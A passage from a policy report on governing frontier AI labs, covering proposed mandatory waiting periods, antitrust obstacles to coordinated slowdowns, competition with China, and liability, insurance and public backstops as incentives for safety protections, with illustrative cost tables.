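Such orders may also discourage labs from cooperating. An anonymous legal expert told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic apparently considered the government's test results inaccurate. The expert asked why another lab would volunteer for testing if the government might then take such drastic action. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expected companies to spend their time competing for political favours. Clear legal standards would reduce both problems, though officials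 could still apply them unfairly.

### What would a legal waiting period cost?

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that models above a computing threshold undergo mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

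His November proposal went further, covering what labs do internally as well as what they sell. As Parekh summarises it, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
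- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, as supervisors do at banks.
- Labs would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that crossed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching progress in safety and security.

Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, attributed the gap to pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

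The longer wait would be a very large performance tax. Take again the lab that trains a new leading model every three months. Its loss depends on how much faster the new model makes its capability research:

| Wait | Time spent using the previous model | Research lost if the new model is 10% faster | Research lost if it is 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 60 days | 66% | 6% | 22% |
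| 90 days | 99% | 9% | 33% |

With a 90-day wait, the lab would almost never use its newest model for this research. It would lose the most when AI speeds up research the most. That is also when Amodei thinks a limit matters most, because the limit is meant to stop AI development from "accelerating out of control".

The rule would be hard to enforce from outside, because outsiders can see when a lab releases a model but not which model its researchers are using. Enforcement would probably depend on the evaluators inside the labs and on a clear line between safety research and capability research. Anthropic's own rule allows the new model to be used for safety research, but much work on training methods could count as either.

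### Why can't the labs just agree to slow down?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If the leading labs signed a contract to delay their next models by 60 days, a court might treat it like any other agreement to restrict supply, even if the labs' only aim was safety.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI labs could argue that a narrow agreement on safety testing is different because it needn't limit prices or output, but an agreement to slow down would be harder to defend.

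In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders in support of slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A lab can lawfully decide on its own to slow down and hope that others follow, so the dispute is over when a series of similar announcements becomes an agreement.

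Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of sharing research or agreeing on tests, but labs would probably want more certainty before agreeing to delay their models.

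A law requiring the delay mostly avoids this problem, because companies that obey it aren't making an agreement with one another. It also prevents a lab from abandoning the delay when a rival gets too close.

### Would China catch up?

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs working in China. In the example with the 50% speed-up, a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce a US lab's research by 22% to 33%. A Chinese lab that otherwise progressed at the same rate would gain about two and a half to four months a year on the US lab. At that pace, a US lead of 6 to 12 months would disappear in roughly one and a half to four and a half years. If the newest model made research only 10% faster, the Chinese lab would gain about a month a year, and the lead would last at least five years.

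Amodei would combine the law with stricter limits on exporting chips to China, so that Chinese labs couldn't use the delay to catch up. This could work if a lack of chips is holding those labs back. Goldstein thinks the US advantage rests mainly on access to computing power, but that China is determined to close the gap. Chip limits might therefore allow a slowdown of a year or two without making a permanent one safe.

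An agreement with China would remove more of the disadvantage, but each side would have to check that the other had slowed down. In a June report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. Goldstein also doubts that China wants a pause, and suspects that it is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to weaken the US lead. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but would not let either side verify a pause.

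This objection is much stronger against waiting periods than against ordinary protections. A 1–3% overhead on inference would hardly affect a lead of several months, and better protection of weights would make it harder for China to catch up by stealing them. The EU's approach also covers Chinese companies that want to sell in Europe, though it can't easily stop people from using a model whose weights they have already downloaded.

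### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Regulation can favour large companies because some of its costs don't depend on a company's size. A safety report that takes ten people to write is a trivial expense for a lab with $20 billion in revenue, but might stop a start-up from competing. The GDPR study supports this, since data costs rose less at larger firms.

The simplest answer is to exempt small companies, which the GDPR mostly didn't do. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the EU code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports. Amodei's plan covers only companies near the frontier. But a revenue threshold can exempt a small company with a very dangerous model, so a threshold based on capability or computing power is safer.

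A rule that slows every frontier lab could also preserve their current ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Whether regulation benefits the leading lab depends on the rule. A waiting period would hurt the company with the best new model most, while a lab too far behind for the law to cover could keep catching up. A capability threshold would stop the leader first, but it could then hold every lab at the same point while the leader kept its existing customers and revenue. Amodei's June proposal would limit the government's blocking power to the four named risks and add protections against favouritism. Those limits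 would matter to competitors as well as to the labs that an official might want to punish.

Support from other leading companies is weak evidence that they would accept the performance cost. According to Parekh, Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed Amodei's September call to slow down within hours of it, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Endorsing a law that doesn't exist yet requires no sacrifice, and the labs may disagree once a bill specifies whose models must be delayed.

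Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed (Parekh). California could then require more than Congress does, but labs might have to follow different rules in different states.

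## Can liability and insurance put a price on weak protection?

A regulator has to decide in advance which protections a lab needs. Liability law instead makes a company pay after it has harmed someone, and leaves the company to work out how to prevent harm. An insurer that covers some of the damages has a reason to charge careless companies more. In principle, a lab with weak protections would then pay higher premiums every year, even before anything went wrong.

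For that to work, four things have to happen:

1. The victim finds out that an AI system caused the harm. If criminals use a model to write malicious software, neither the victim nor the victim's insurer may ever learn this, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out.
2. A court makes the developer pay. It might instead blame the customer who deployed the model, or the developer might not have enough money.
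3. The insurer charges riskier labs more, which it can do only if it can tell which labs are riskier.
4. The insurer offers a discount for a protection or refuses cover without it, and the lab values this more than the protection costs.

Insurance can also make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Cristian Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI systems.

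### Will courts make developers pay?

Courts have set few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful a developer has to be, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. One option for victims is to prove negligence, meaning that the developer didn't take reasonable care. American courts sometimes judge this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, including harm to strangers.

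That comparison could change a lab's decision. In an earlier example, a protection costing $1 billion would prevent $3 billion a year in expected harm. The lab would bear only $600 million of that harm, so it wouldn't buy the protection. A court could find that choice negligent and make the lab pay for the rest of the harm.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that negligence is hard to prove while norms about reasonable AI safety are still emerging. The legal scholar Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law could still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another legal scholar, said that courts could often infer fault without understanding how a model works, just as they could if a self-driving car ran a red light. A protection with a 1% overhead that most labs already use will probably become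 part of reasonable care sooner than one with a 20% overhead that only one lab has adopted.

The lawsuits that come closest to testing this question are about chatbots. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI, and seven more families sued AI developers in November 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). If the families win, labs will have a stronger reason to let their chatbots refuse requests and interrupt conversations more often, but not necessarily to spend more on protecting their model weights.

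In the best-known large payment, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which had nothing to do with weak safeguards. In other cases, the company using the AI has paid or been sued. Air Canada paid 812 Canadian dollars over false information from its chatbot, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing who is liable for discrimination by hiring software. The Air Canada and Workday examples come from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

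Even though the victim and culprit were obvious, the Hugging Face breach hadn't led to a payment when CSIS published its report. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It had asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models did and $100 million in computing for shared defences, but OpenAI hadn't agreed.

Customers with contracts can't always recover much either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $200,000 a year on OpenAI's models and loses $5 million because of them could recover only 4% of its loss. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic and others promise to cover claims against their customers. These limits don't apply to people who never signed the contract.

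The US government hasn't taken a consistent position on developer liability. In March 2026, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). That would remove liability for much of the harm that safeguard classifiers are meant to prevent. By October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. That month, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

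In a passage of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, but that liability alone can't ensure safety.

The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. It has extended its product liability law to cover software, but the older version produced few successful claims.

### Would a cheaper premium pay for a 1% overhead?

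Suppose the illustrative lab, which spends $10 billion a year on inference, buys $300 million of cover for $30 million a year. Its insurer believes that a protection with a 1% overhead would reduce the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount from 6% to 3%. This would lower the insurer's expected payments by $9 million a year, all of which it would pass on to the lab as a 30% discount.

The lab would save $9 million but spend $100 million. Even a free policy would save it only $30 million. The policy would have to cover about $3.3 billion for the same three-point reduction to save the lab $100 million.

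A fair discount also doesn't make the lab more careful than it would be without insurance, because an uninsured lab pays its own claims and would save the same $9 million on average by reducing them. Insurance strengthens the incentive only if the insurer judges the risk better than the lab does, or if the policy covers more than the lab could pay from its own assets.

The calculation is different for the protections that ordinary cyber insurers ask for. A company with 1,000 employees might spend $50,000 a year on multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. If its insurance costs $200,000 a year, a 30% discount would save it $60,000, which is more than it spends on the login system.

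An insurer can also refuse to cover a lab that lacks a protection, but a rich lab could go without insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, more than 400 times the cover in this example. Insurance for directors might give insurers more influence, because directors can be personally liable and may refuse to serve without it.

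### What cyber insurers changed

Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s and took about 20 years to become mainstream. Insurers didn't foresee a large rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled premiums for many customers, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Many insurers now require multi-factor login, encryption and firewalls.

These requirements probably made the controls more common. CSIS says that insurers' questionnaires became a standard security checklist for companies. But Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall risk, for several reasons:

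- Questionnaires often miss how a company has set up a control. A firm can truthfully say it uses multi-factor login even if some of its important accounts don't have it.
- Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security often saves nothing.
- Brokers and customers resist intrusive inspections, and an insurer that insists on them may lose business to one that doesn't.
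- Insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. Their own claims records may not show which controls were in place, partly because lawyers don't want that information to come out in a lawsuit.

Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Sanjose (2026) reported in November, in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask*, that the renewal forms still lag behind attackers' tactics.

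The controls cyber insurers demanded use very little computing. Persuading a company to make its staff enter a code is much easier than persuading a lab to give up 10% of its throughput, so even a clear success in cyber insurance would be weak evidence that insurers can get labs to adopt protections that reduce throughput. These controls also may not prevent AI accidents. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

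### Who can buy AI cover in late 2026?

Most older business policies don't mention AI, so people generally assume that they cover it. Insurers are now removing that cover. CSIS cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. More than 60 insurance groups have filed such requests, mostly using standard wording that became available in January. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover for a claim because somebody wrongly accused it of using AI.

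Insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. Still, Rosanes (2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were already in force, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

A small group of insurers sells AI cover instead, and some of them require tests:

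- AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer. The customer's AI agent has to meet a standard called AIUC-1, which outside testers check every quarter.
- Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse.
- Armilla covers up to $25 million for problems such as false answers and poor performance.
- AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT.

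AIUC's tests come closest to making the chain work as intended, because a customer has to prove its protections before it gets cover. But these policies are too small to influence a frontier lab. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, published by the Financial Times in October 2025, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower.

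Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026)). The company also warned investors in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)).

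OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy further cover from other insurers. But if it keeps all the risk, no outside insurer has money at stake or a reason to inspect the lab.

### Did this autumn's attacks raise premiums?

Cyber insurance was still getting cheaper in September, even as AI attacks accelerated (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). Prices were still falling in early October, when JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of a tenfold increase in AI cyber risk (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). In November the insurer Coalition said that AI attacks could increase both claims and premiums (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition*).

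By early December, US cyber insurance prices had levelled off after 13 quarters of decline, and S&P thought they might rise in the second half of 2027 (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). The attacks may have helped stop the decline, but it might have ended anyway after more than three years. These prices cover businesses in general, so they don't show what insurers charge AI labs.

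Insurance terms have begun to change, though it's unclear whether the autumn attacks are the reason. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the industry's standard policy wording, confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. That was before OpenAI revealed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Existing cyber policies may not cover an AI agent that goes wrong if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

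Some safety measures make it harder for insurers to set a price. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, so insurers couldn't examine it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote in a June analysis, cited by CSIS, that this left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurers need many past claims to estimate a fair premium. Car insurers have them, but an AI-assisted biological attack or a theft of frontier weights may have no useful precedent. The AI losses in CSIS's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion, so an insurer can learn very little from an average.

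Insurers also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million, so expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 use the same model and would all suffer the loss from a single defect, the insurer has a 1% yearly chance of owing $10 billion. Expected claims are the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the worst year.

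The largest disasters could cost more than the lab is worth. Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A protection that halves the risk would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the lab just $50 million. At a 1% overhead, the protection costs the illustrative lab $100 million, so the lab rejects it even though the benefit to society is five times the cost. In the worst cases, such as human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim.

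### Compulsory cover and public backstops

Several proposals copy the US Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has divided the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. The operator's private insurance pays first, then all operators contribute to a shared fund, and the federal government backs both. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar three-layer system with compulsory private cover.

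In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout prefers a narrow insurance requirement that applies to a few major developers, covers only catastrophic risks, and prevents labs from relying on captives, which are insurers they own. One specialist insurer would cover all the developers, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) argue that a mutual could enforce standards, review members' incidents and share safety research.

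With a shared fund, one lab's weak safeguards would raise its competitors' expected costs, giving them a financial reason to object. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that a related proposal, in which frontier labs would jointly pay damages that one of them couldn't afford, would counteract the race by giving labs a reason to stop a competitor from cutting corners.

The amount of cover matters a lot. This table repeats the earlier calculation, in which a protection reduces the yearly chance of a full claim by three percentage points:

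| Cover | Reduction in expected claims | Overhead this would pay for at the illustrative lab |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, AIUC's maximum | $1.5 million | 0.015% |
| $300 million, OpenAI's reported maximum | $9 million | 0.09% |
| $500 million, the proposed private layer | $15 million | 0.15% |
| $20 billion, a possible industry fund | $600 million | 6% |

The last row is a generous estimate, because a $20 billion claim is much less likely than a $50 million one and a three-point reduction may not be possible. A lab as rich as Anthropic could pay $20 billion itself, so the requirement would help mainly by making the lab take a rare risk seriously every year. For a smaller lab, the requirement would also guarantee victims money they couldn't otherwise recover.

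*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against risks too large for any private insurer. Each developer would pay a fee based on its risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. This could put a price on a disaster that has never happened, but a lab's yearly fee would depend heavily on expert opinion, and the experts might disagree.

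Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers know enough to choose the right safeguards, and expect them to be more help in limiting lawsuits than in limiting accidents. They would start by requiring companies to report incidents, which would give insurers and regulators better data. Legally requiring companies to buy insurance doesn't give insurers that knowledge, though a specialist insurer with access to every major lab might learn faster than dozens of ordinary insurers.

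Public money can also encourage carelessness. The July report warned that the US backstop for terrorism insurance works like a subsidy, and CSIS prefers a system where the industry pays first. Even then, nuclear power is an imperfect model. The US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. Lawyers could spend years arguing over whether such losses count as one catastrophe. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed about $1.4 billion, partly over the meaning of an "act of war", and didn't settle until January 2024.

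The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a market will develop without government help, as it did for cyber risk. They may be right about ordinary business losses, for which insurers already sell some cover. But cyber insurers have stayed cautious about very large losses, which gives less reason for optimism about insuring AI catastrophes.

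CSIS also recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research. Connecticut has passed a law that lets verification count as evidence in a company's favour in court, starting with a pilot in July 2027. A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that a verified company isn't liable for the kinds of harm the verification covered. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers don't lose money when they are wrong, whereas insurers do. Under the Ohio bill, a lab that found a lenient verifier could reduce its liability with little overhead.
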